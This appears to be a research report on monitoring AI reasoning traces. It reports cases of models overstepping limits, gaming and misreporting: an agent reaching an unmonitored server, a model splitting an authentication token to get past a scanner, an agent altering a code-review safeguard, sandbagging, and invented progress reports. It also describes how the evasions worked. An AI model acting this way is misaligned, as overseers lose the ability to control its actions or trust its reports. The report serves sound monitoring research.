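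That last monitor was tuned to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. Astra still got past it at least once. It sent model requests to an unmonitored server in the middle of legitimate work, and its description of the change as a narrow, isolated test made the monitor more lenient.

This evidence favours reading the trace and the actions together over relying on either alone. The trace is most useful when the actions are ambiguous and the model has no particular reason to disguise its thinking, as with the refund assistant's goodwill plan.

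### What OpenAI's monitors found in its own coding agents

Staged tests can't measure how often a company's agents misbehave in ordinary work. In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed results from a monitor that covered nearly all of its staff's use of coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the full log of each session, including messages, traces, tool calls and their results, within 30 minutes after the session ended. The model assigned a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to people.

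The monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions, or at most roughly one in 10,000, triggered moderate alerts, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system.

OpenAI's monitor flagged every session that employees had reported, and others they had not. This is encouraging, but staff reports are an easy test, because people report what they notice, and the more visible misbehaviour is probably also the easiest for a monitor to find. The monitor also had a perfect score on a separate sabotage test, which OpenAI considered easier than real use in several respects. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic. AISI likewise treated its cheating monitor's counts as a lower bound.

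One of the flagged agents received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a payload in small steps so that no single step looked bad, before settling on an approach that complied. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to its own instructions, which had encouraged it. Rewording the instructions made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

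OpenAI has not published a comparison with a second monitor that checked the same sessions without the traces. The 1,000 alerts show that a monitor with full access finds things worth investigating, but not how many of them it would have found from the commands alone.

A case in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) suggests that detecting misconduct sometimes doesn't require reading the reasoning. An internal model, built to work unsupervised for long periods, tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when the program ran. It stated that it was trying to get round the scanner in both its reasoning trace and its comments to the user. The scanner, however,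 checked only one action at a time.

OpenAI paused the model and added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops and can halt it. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems partly due to luck, because one miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if it had not timed out.

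### Trace-based figures in the Astra report

The simulation of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI ran before releasing Astra also relied on traces, since the monitor judged misconduct from the model's reasoning. OpenAI ran the same tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Share of tasks flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Severity 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |

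In one of the more serious flagged cases, Astra was asked to look into duplicate notifications, found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live, then tried to deploy unreviewed code.

Astra's rate of serious flags is less than half Sol's. Its behaviour probably improved, because it also did better on several tests that measured actions directly. But OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's traces are less likely to include incriminating information, and a monitor that judges from the trace will raise fewer flags if the trace contains fewer admissions. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much each effect contributed.

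Traces also revealed reasoning that the models did not act on. In 43% of the runs that OpenAI sampled on a set of very hard hacking problems, Sol speculated about whether other agents were present and how to contact them. Astra did so in under 4%. It arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases, and an action monitor would have detected only those attempts.

In AISI's tests of Astra, the reasoning trace helped to distinguish knowing violations from confusion. AISI gave the model simulated hacking tasks and watched for attacks on targets outside the permitted scope. Astra often asked for permission before certain actions, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, the trace described the messages as automated. Without the trace, an investigator might have concluded that Astra had mistaken them for approval.

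### Deception, and problems that users don't notice

The clearest published accuracy figures for detecting deception come from OpenAI's 2025 safety report on GPT-5, as described by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The report found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning version. The monitor that read the reasoning traces detected 84% of the real cases, and 81% of its flags were correct. At those rates, 1,000 flags would include 810 real cases and 190 false alarms, and the monitor would miss about 154 other real cases. Because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel, the overall percentage can be roughly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

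The Astra report measures deception mainly from what the model tells the user. In one test, the task calls for a web search but the search tool is broken, and the grader checks whether the final message admits this. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. A checkpoint could catch this kind of deception without reading the model's reasoning, by comparing a claim such as "I searched" with the record of tool calls. It would need the reasoning to catch a statement that is deceptive only because the model believed something else.

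A monitor can find some misconduct from the conversation alone. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes an OpenAI project in which reasoning models judged past ChatGPT conversations. The models looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then considered whether something ChatGPT had done might explain it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

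Some of the problems were obvious to the user, such as an assistant that promised to work in the background and invented progress reports for hours. Users seemed to miss others. For example, one user asked for help rewriting increasingly desperate messages asking another person for a gift card. A judge identified a possible romance scam and noted that ChatGPT had earlier warned against asking for money. The conversation reached the judge only because the user's messages sounded distressed.

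On a test set labelled by human experts, more capable judges were better both at finding real problems without false alarms and at estimating their severity, with GPT-5 beating o3 and o3 beating o1. Using a stronger monitor helped more here than in the reward-hacking experiments, perhaps because the evidence was in the text and the hard part was interpreting it.

These judges worked offline and read the conversation, not the trace, so they are closer to log reviewers than to a checkpoint. Because their method searches for worsening moods, it would also miss violations that please the customer, such as a forbidden $180 refund.

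### Harmful or private material behind a clean answer

Sometimes the trace is itself the problem, rather than evidence of misconduct elsewhere, because it contains dangerous instructions or someone's medical record that the answer properly refuses to give. A monitor that checks only the answer will pass such a response, which is correct if nobody ever sees the trace. But some products display the trace, companies store it in logs, and some systems feed it back into the next turn.

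In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing safety classifiers handle harmful traces. They collected 1,993 harmless and harmful prompts in English and Chinese and gave them to four models, two of which had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse. This produced 5,000 usable sets of prompt, trace and answer. Three other models labelled each part safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people stepped in where the models could not quote evidence for a label.

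About 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers were unsafe, but a trace and its answer often differed in safety. Some unsafe traces led to safe refusals, including one in which a model worked through ways to get a banned item past airport security and then declined to help. *HarmThoughts* (2026), which sorts harmful behaviour in traces into 16 categories, similarly notes that two answers can look equally safe after very different reasoning.

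Wu and colleagues then ran 18 classifiers on each part. The F1 scores below combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the classifier judged | Average F1, 18 classifiers | Best classifier on traces (YuFeng-XGuard-8B): F1 | Its misses | Its false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 66.3 | 84.3 | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Answer | 70.5 | 86.1 | 10.6% | 14.8% |

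So traces are harder to judge than answers, though only slightly for the best classifier. Part of the reason may be that most of these classifiers learned from prompts and answers. Traces also often raise dangerous ideas only to reject them. Reading the trace gave little protection when the user disguised the request with a cipher or a computer encoding. The best classifier's score on traces fell to 38.9, and its score on answers fell just as far.

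Private data gives a more direct measure of what appears only in the trace. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports a test of four models on 1,000 tasks each, in which the risk was that an agent would reveal a sensitive conclusion. Reviewers checked each trace and each answer separately:

| | Answer leaks | Answer doesn't leak |
|---|---|---|
| Trace leaks | 2,855 | 440 |
| Trace doesn't leak | 402 | 303 |

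Reading only the answers would find 3,257 leaking responses. Reading the traces as well would find another 440, or 11% of all the responses. Reading only the traces would miss 402 leaks that reached the user, so here too the traces can't replace the answers.

How often protected data appears only in the reasoning trace varies widely between models. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models a system prompt with three invented personal records and a rule against disclosing anyone's data to anyone else. In settings that included a hospital portal and a tax office, an ordinary logged-in user asked for another person's details, directly or by a trick. Across four families of reasoning models, between 3% and 49% of replies exposed protected data in the trace but not in the answer.

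Turning reasoning on could make a model look safer than it was. For Qwen3 8B, a small Chinese model, the share of answers that leaked personal data fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked it in either the answer or the reasoning trace. An instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model. When Olmo 3 7B Think's earlier reasoning was kept in the conversation, 8 of 57 follow-up replies repeated part of a record that had appeared only in that reasoning.

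Showing a summary instead of the raw trace may not prevent leaks. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, almost never revealed a password in its answers but often did in the reasoning summaries its interface returned. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) offers a reason for this difference between answers and traces. Among 200 hand-labelled leaks, those in traces came mostly from the model mechanically recalling the data while it worked, while those in answers had more varied causes that depended on the situation.

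If a checkpoint blocked the whole reply because of a leak of this kind, it would also block a correct refusal. It makes more sense to deliver the answer and withhold or delete the trace, so the checkpoint has to judge the two separately.

The trace can also reveal a leak that is hard to see in the answer. Otroshi Shahreza asked whether a person in the records had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, the larger Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one. For people without one, it refused only 25% of the time and usually answered "no", so a refusal strongly suggested a diagnosis. An output-only monitor would see a refusal containing no personal data, but the trace showed the model looking up the diagnosis before it refused. A monitor with the right instructions could have recognised the problem, though nobody has tested whether one would.

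| Type of problem | Does the trace add to the output alone? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tasks | Yes, a great deal when the model states its plan | Good: direct comparison on the same runs, repeated in later tests |
| Influence of a hint or other outside pressure | Usually, and more so with longer traces | Good for the average; results vary by test and model |
| Sandbagging | Yes in principle, since the output looks the same as inability | Weak: few reliable measurements, and Astra evaded specialised monitors when told to |
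| Openly destructive actions | Little | Moderate: OpenAI's own tests |
| Sabotage that the agent tries to hide | Some, but the actions are better evidence than the trace | Moderate: staged tests with instructed agents |
| Rule-breaking in everyday coding work | Probably, mainly by showing intent | Moderate for detection, weak for the trace's share of it |
| Deceiving the user | Probably, where tool records can't settle the matter | Moderate: accuracy figures for one monitor, with no comparison without the trace |
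| Bad advice and other problems users overlook | Unknown | Moderate that judges find them from conversations alone |
| Harmful content only in the trace | Yes, by definition | Good that it occurs; classifiers judge traces somewhat less well than answers |
| Private data only in the trace | Yes: 11% of responses in one study, 3–49% by model in another | Good: several independent studies |

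## Can a checkpoint tell sound reasoning from faulty reasoning?

A model that plans to cheat often writes something a monitor can recognise with little knowledge of the task, such as "Let's hack" or a code for skipping an approval. Faulty reasoning rarely contains such a marker. When the refund assistant counted 29 days instead of 34, its trace read just like a correct one. A monitor can catch that mistake with one subtraction, but for harder questions it needs roughly as much knowledge of the physics or the programming language as the model has. It also usually has no correct answer to compare against, because people usually ask the model questions they don't already have answers to.

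### Six kinds of faulty reasoning

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines sound reasoning by three properties. The trace must stick to the task the user set, each step must follow from the question and the earlier steps, and the whole must progress towards an answer. The paper sorts violations into six categories and illustrates them with one school problem: Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? The answer is 72.

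| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The model misreads the question | Takes "half as many" to mean twice as many: 48 + 96 = 144 |
| Logical fallacy | A step doesn't follow from what came before | Sales halved in May, so the two-month total halves too: 24 |
| Calculation error | The model picks the right procedure but slips in carrying it out | 48 + 24 = 62 |
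| Reasoning loop | The model repeats itself and never finishes | Rechecks 48 ÷ 2 = 24 again and again |
| Goal deviation | The model drifts away from the question | Moves on to the history of the paper clip |
| Premature conclusion | The model gives an answer with no reasoning behind it | "The answer is 96" |

Three doctoral students sorted 2,429 faulty traces into these categories and marked the first bad step in each. Without an attack, the mistakes were mostly logical fallacies, calculation errors and misreadings. The BadChain attack, which plants misleading worked examples in the prompt, produced goal deviation in 92% of its traces. The Deadlock attack, which uses specially crafted input, mostly produced loops. A sudden run of loops could therefore be a sign of tampering, although loops also happen without an attacker.

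### Following the trace as it grows

Wang and colleagues' monitor is an ordinary language model with a detailed prompt. Software cuts the trace into steps, at each blank line or after 512 tokens, and sends the monitor the newest step along with the problem and all earlier steps. The monitor reports whether the new step contains an error and gives a confidence level. If there is an error, it also identifies which of the six kinds it is and quotes the faulty words. The model is halted at the first error reported. The researchers prompt the monitor to ignore guesses and questions such as "Maybe X is true", because models often try out ideas they later drop. The design needs the raw trace, so it can't be used with services that return only a summary.

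The main test measured how often a monitor picked out the first bad step in 600 faulty traces, 100 from each of six sources. The false-alarm rates came from separate sets of correct traces.

| Monitor | How it works | First bad step found | False alarms (two sets of correct traces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' monitor, running on Gemini 3 Flash | Prompt with the six categories | 92.0% | 2.1%, 5.8% |
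| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Model trained to score steps in mathematics | 74.3% | 3.6%, 41.1% |
| LCM | GPT-4o with a prompt to find factual errors | 53.5% | 84.5%, 90.5% |
| SelfCheck | Rewrites each step and compares the two versions | 33.1% | 59.1%, 53.5% |
| PIGuard | Classifier for instructions planted by attackers | 4.7% | 33.7%, 67.5% |

The comparison with PIGuard is not very informative because PIGuard was not designed to follow an argument. The trained step scorer is the more meaningful comparison, and it did nearly as well on false alarms in one of the two sets. How much the list of categories helps depends on the model. Without the list, Gemini 3 Flash found only 59% of the first bad steps, while the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B found 89%, compared with 90% when it had the list.

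The monitor scored lowest on logical fallacies, at 77%. Its six category scores average exactly to its overall score, as they would if there were 100 traces per category. This is slightly puzzling, because Wang and colleagues describe taking 100 from each source. A low score for fallacies would still make sense, since a fallacy may contain no false fact or arithmetic error, and the monitor then has to judge whether the conclusion follows.

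The 92% probably overstates what a checkpoint would achieve on difficult work. Four of the six sources were attacks, which leave obvious damage, and much of the material was school mathematics and simple logic puzzles. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that a larger version of the trained step scorer did much worse on recent, very hard mathematics problems, where its score for identifying errors fell from 78.3 to 37.3. The monitor looks most convincing as a defence against attacks. It cut BadChain's success rate on one model from 89% to 0.5%, and stopped Deadlock's loops after an average of 52 tokens instead of about 8,200.

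### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

None of the six faulty solutions to the clips problem reaches 72, so anyone who knew the answer could reject them without reading the reasoning. A flawed trace that ends in the right answer is harder to catch. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for such traces without planting errors. They gave 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each model for a solution in numbered steps.

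Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated labels for all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had right answers but at least one false step. Abandoning an approach didn't count as an error, but making a false claim along the way did. The labelling was difficult even for the labellers. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time, and when both named a faulty step, they named the same one only 51% of the time.

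Eight models then acted as monitors, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written a third of the solutions. Each read the problem and the complete solution, then reported whether any step was false and, if so, which false step came first. Without the right answer, their average balanced accuracy was 0.637. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound solutions passed, so guessing scores 0.5.) Stronger monitors did much better. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the eight, flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and 4% of the sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97% of the flawed ones but also 92% of the sound ones, which makes it nearly useless. On average, the monitors correctly identified the first false step in only 26% of the flawed solutions.

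Yeadon and colleagues next gave the monitors the right answer, along with a warning that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step. Average balanced accuracy rose to 0.796. Nearly all the improvement in detection came from solutions with wrong answers, where the detection rate rose from about 65% to 95%. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the rate fell from about 52% to 44%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888 while missing all 24 of these solutions.

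A false answer key did much more damage. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than with the true key, and 39 points fewer than with no key. Fable 5 flagged 83% of them without a key and 19% with the false one. In 98 of the 177 cases where a monitor had located the first error exactly without a key, it passed the solution when given the false one. When sound solutions came with wrong keys, flags rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new flags the monitor blamed a correct step in the middle of the working.

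Faulty answer keys are a realistic concern. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 exam questions they examined closely had a bad official answer. A checkpoint normally has no key, so the relevant scores are those from monitors working without one.

The researchers also had the monitors judge one step at a time with the later steps hidden, much as Wang and colleagues' monitor does. Average balanced accuracy fell to 0.614, partly because false alarms add up over a long solution. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently, it will flag about 22% of sound twelve-step solutions, since $1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 0.22$. Fable 5 still raised few false alarms, while the weaker monitors were affected most.

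Only two of the 24 flawed solutions had a real hole in the argument for the answer, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as lucky guesses. One of the two answered a question about whether the frequency of a violin's vibration goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but it had reasoned about the vibration's loudness, which also goes down. Blocking the other 22 answers would mostly have annoyed people, because their errors didn't affect the result. In eight of them the model made the error on a side track or repaired it later, seven contained a false remark that the answer didn't need, and seven had a harmless slip in the working.

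The same pattern turns up in software security, where a model can correctly call code unsafe for a reason that doesn't hold. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) uses a judge to look for these errors. No labels exist for them, so the paper tested the judge by inserting known errors into valid reasoning.

### Two errors that cancel

Suppose the customer bought the headphones on 3 March and asks for a refund on 6 April, 34 days later. The assistant's trace goes like this:

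1. March has 30 days, so 30 − 3 = 27 days of March remained after the purchase.
2. April adds 6 days, and the day of purchase counts as one more: 6 + 1 = 7.
3. 27 + 7 = 34 days, which is more than 30, so the refund isn't allowed.

March has 31 days, so the first step comes out one day short. The second step adds a day that doesn't belong, because the 30 days start the day after the purchase, and this cancels the first error.

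| Check | What it does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Compares 34 with the result from a date calculator | Pass |
| Arithmetic check | Recalculates each equation | Pass, because all three equations are true |
| Full step check | Compares every claim with the calendar and the refund policy | Fail at step 1, and again at step 2 |
| Fluent-reading monitor | Judges whether the trace is orderly and the conclusion plausible | Probably pass |

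The customer gets the correct decision, so for this response the answer check is arguably the most useful of the four. But a customer who buys on 6 April and returns on 6 May is on day 30 and should also get a refund. Because April does have 30 days, only the second error remains, and the assistant gets 24 + 7 = 31 and refuses. Correcting only the length of March in the first trace would also make the result worse, giving 35.

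Errors cancel in real traces too. In one of Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions, the same spurious factor appeared in both halves of a calculation, and the two errors cancelled because the factor's square was one.

### Does a valid trace mean a correct answer?

Measuring how often an answer is correct but its trace is not, or the reverse, requires problems in which a program can check every step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a generator of artificial school arithmetic problems in which each quantity depends on others. The generator records these dependencies, so a program can check whether a trace defines each quantity before using it, calculates it from the right inputs, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity the question asked for.

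Researchers trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, only on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, some harder than any it had seen.

| Operations needed | Correct answers that had an invalid trace | Valid traces that led to a correct answer | Invalid traces that led to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
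| 15 | 0.5% (20 of 4,047) | 99.5% (4,027 of 4,047) | 41% (20 of 49) |
| 20 | 7.5% (256 of 3,410) | 96.0% (3,154 of 3,286) | 31.6% (256 of 810) |
| 23 | 31.6% (750 of 2,376) | 93.7% (1,626 of 1,735) | 31.8% (750 of 2,361) |

A checkpoint that treated a valid trace as a sign of a correct answer would be fairly reliable here, even on the hardest problems. Most of the exceptions the researchers examined occurred because the checker verifies the inputs to each step but not how the step combines them. One trace passed even though it multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile.

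The other inferences are much weaker. At 23 operations, a checkpoint that blocked every invalid trace would stop 1,611 wrong answers but also 750 correct ones. Nearly a third of correct answers had invalid traces, so a correct answer does not reliably show that its trace was valid.

About half of those 750 invalid traces had a fault visible in the trace itself, usually a symbol that was never defined. The faults in the other 384 showed only when the checker compared the trace with the problem. None of the 750 failed because of an arithmetic error, so checking the arithmetic would not have caught them.

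The mistakes mostly didn't affect the answer because the wrong input happened to have the same value as the right one, or because a later step multiplied it by zero. These coincidences are unusually common in iGSM, where every number is a remainder after division by 23 and zeros turn up often, so the 31.6% shouldn't be read as an estimate for large commercial models. The trend is more worrying than the figure, because errors increased faster in the traces than in the answers as the problems moved beyond the training range. Testing a checkpoint on routine cases may therefore give a false impression of how it will perform on unusual ones.

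Puduppully and colleagues also trained a version of the model on traces whose opening sentences they had scrambled. This version also wrote scrambled openings, so none of its traces was valid, yet it answered 60% of the 23-operation problems correctly, about as many as the original model. A checkpoint that passed only valid traces would have blocked every answer, including the correct ones.

### What a program can check

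When reasoning is written in ordinary prose, arithmetic is the easiest part to check mechanically. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) checked it in school-mathematics solutions by LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model. In 67% of the wrong solutions, every equation was true. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. The model started by multiplying 16 by 3, which was irrelevant to the problem, and reached $82 without making an arithmetic error.

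Hegde's remedy is to apply the steps in the trace to a slightly different question and compare the result with the model's own answer to that question. If the eggs cost $5, the steps give $205, but the model answered $450. A mismatch suggests an error. This test caught 81% of the misread questions and wrong plans, but it also rejected 46% of the correct solutions, largely because the model is so unreliable that it often gets the second question wrong. The test would also miss a mistake that the model made both times.

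Catching a bad solution doesn't produce a good one. If a retry repairs a share $R$ of the wrong answers that a checkpoint flags and spoils a share $D$ of the right ones, retrying helps only when the share of flags that are correct is above

$$\frac{D}{R + D}$$

With Hegde's measured values of 12.3% and 74.6%, this comes to 86%. The arithmetic-based detector was just above that threshold, at 88%. Retrying produced eight more correct answers in 1,319 questions, which could easily be chance.

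A more ambitious approach translates the whole trace into something a computer can run. In *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites each step in a small formal language. A program then checks the calculations, makes sure no step relies on a later one, and tests any condition that can be written as a formula, such as a robot staying out of a forbidden square. A language model still has to judge the steps that depend on the meaning of ordinary words.

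When a check fails, the original model gets a description of the error and tries again. With this help, a Qwen reasoning model solved 27 of 30 competition problems instead of 25, and its success rate at planning a robot's route rose from 60% to 89%. On puzzles about family relationships, where there is little to calculate, a simpler method that uses only prompts did just as well. Repair also depends on finding the original error, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step a checker rejects may only reveal an earlier error.

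The translation is the weak point because a translator that has read the trace may leave out a condition that the trace violates, and the program will then miss the violation. Zhong and colleagues therefore have a model write down the problem's conditions before any model translates the trace.

Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, has the same difficulty. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, but someone still has to decide whether that statement matches the original step. *HERMES* (2025) describes a system that translates each step into Lean and back into English, then uses a language model to judge whether the two English versions match. Lean-based systems can also reject correct proofs. In a test of another such system, *LeanSide* (2026), experts judged 56 proofs fully correct, but the system marked 11 of them as containing an error and four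 as incomplete.

If an argument has no formal version, the checkpoint has to rely on a model's reading of it. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 judged 48 olympiad proofs that all contained critical errors, and accepted seven. Giving it a correct solution for comparison didn't fix the problem. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that language models can easily mistake false proofs for valid ones when the proofs are written in a rigorous style and the mathematics is unfamiliar.

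A program can calculate from the shop's order records alone how many days have passed, but it can't determine whether a customer who writes that the headphones "crackle a bit on the left" is reporting a defect that the policy covers. A monitor can check whether the assistant quoted the message and the policy accurately, but deciding whether the policy covers the complaint requires judgement, and a person at the shop may reasonably disagree with both models.

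## What does a checkpoint miss when the trace leaves out what drove the answer?

A monitor can confirm that the refund assistant quoted the complaint and the policy accurately, and judge its conclusion reasonable. But if the customer's threat to post a bad review determined the answer and the trace never mentions the threat, the trace contains no false step for the monitor to detect.

### Planting a hint

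Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons, so they supply one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They keep the cases in which the model switches to B and check whether the trace mentions the professor. If 40 answers out of 100 switch and 10 of those 40 traces mention the hint, the model's acknowledgement rate is 25%. The other 60 cases are excluded because the hint had no visible effect.

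*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this kind of test to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They gave models worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. Both shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace can still be incomplete, although OpenAI has found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

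Young ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 downloadable reasoning models and collected 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% of those that appealed to the user's opinion.

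In Young's data, keyword matching gives acknowledgement rates of about 87.5% for traces but only 28.6% for answers, so a monitor that read only the answers would have found far fewer acknowledgements. Keyword matching can overcount, because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. Young also found that three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, which makes small differences between studies hard to interpret.

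### Does an omission make the trace false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete traces with false ones. A trace compresses a large amount of computation into a few sentences, so it can omit something without being false. On three small models, they found that at least 80% of the traces behind switched answers omitted the hint, similar to earlier findings. In one of several further tests, they replaced each of these traces with three dots. The answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings and for 60% in one, so those traces had contributed to the answer despite omitting the hint.

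*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers insert text into the trace. Before the insertion, two Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1 included an expected item in over 99% of their answers. Afterward, the Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 26% or 44% of the time, depending on the inserted text. Traces clearly affect answers, but the experiment doesn't establish whether everything that affects an answer appears in the trace.

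Zaman and Srivastava also tried sampling. If an omission is only a matter of compression, another attempt at the same question may produce a trace that does mention the hint. Suppose a model follows the hint in $n$ attempts and mentions it in $c$ of them. The chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen traces mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for one model at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. Extra attempts barely helped when the hint was in metadata or in a visual mark beside the right option.

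The result is more useful to someone studying a model than to someone running a checkpoint. If 10 traces in 100 mention the hint, a random sample of 16 from the 100 will include at least one mention about 84% of the time, but a checkpoint that reads one trace has a 10% chance of finding a mention. If the assistant's trace leaves out the review threat, it makes little difference to the shop whether the trace is false or merely incomplete.

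### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Scott Emmons and colleagues offered a more practical defence of monitoring in 2025. As Dhoot explains in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, they distinguished between two uses of a trace. A model may write it to justify an answer it has already reached, in which case it can leave out the real reason without affecting the answer. Or it may need the trace to work the answer out, in which case the working has to appear there. The hints in the earlier tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues argued that dangerous plans are likely to be harder to work out, so monitors should have more reasoning to read in the most serious cases.

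Emmons and colleagues compared simple hints, which give the answer outright, with complex hints, which the model has to decode. One of Dhoot's complex hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the hint points to C. Emmons and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them. With a complex hint, the models chose the hinted answer hardly more often than they did without it, and when they did follow the hint, they decoded it openly in the trace.

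Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, using questions that each model could usually answer correctly without a hint. Every model silently followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points.

Part of that drop is a drop in how often models took the hint, which is different from being open about it. Dhoot acknowledges that the experiment can't separate models that couldn't decode a hint from models that were less inclined to use it. A further test suggests that openness is partly a habit. Dhoot measured how much each model needed its trace to decode various puzzles, then how often it hid its use of them. Concealment stayed below 30% throughout, even where the model could have solved the puzzle without writing out its reasoning. Korbak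 and colleagues had said it was unclear how much trace monitoring works because models need to reason aloud, and how much because they tend to. The distinction matters because a habit is easier to lose than a need, and the need varies between models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do multi-digit multiplications in one step that most of the others had to write out.

In August 2025, the evaluation organisation METR published the strongest evidence for the necessity argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR tested 131 clues of varying difficulty, attached to mathematics problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple choice, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't have understood the clue without writing out its reasoning. It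 found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue, and those may have been labelling errors.

METR used what it calls a relaxed definition of faithfulness, which counts a trace as faithful if it includes the steps for using the clue. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace that contains the correct calculation passes even if it attributes the numbers to a dream. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models were unreliable even with complex clues. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues consistently, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

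METR then had o3 judge from the problem, trace and answer whether the model had used a clue, without telling o3 whether a clue had been given. This detector caught 99.3% of clue use and correctly passed 96.2% of the honest solutions. It still caught 99% of clue use when the clue was trivial and the trace often didn't mention it. This is probably because a model can't fake a solution to a problem it can't solve. When the right answer appears after pages of failed attempts, a monitor can detect that the trace has left something out.

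### Details mentioned in passing

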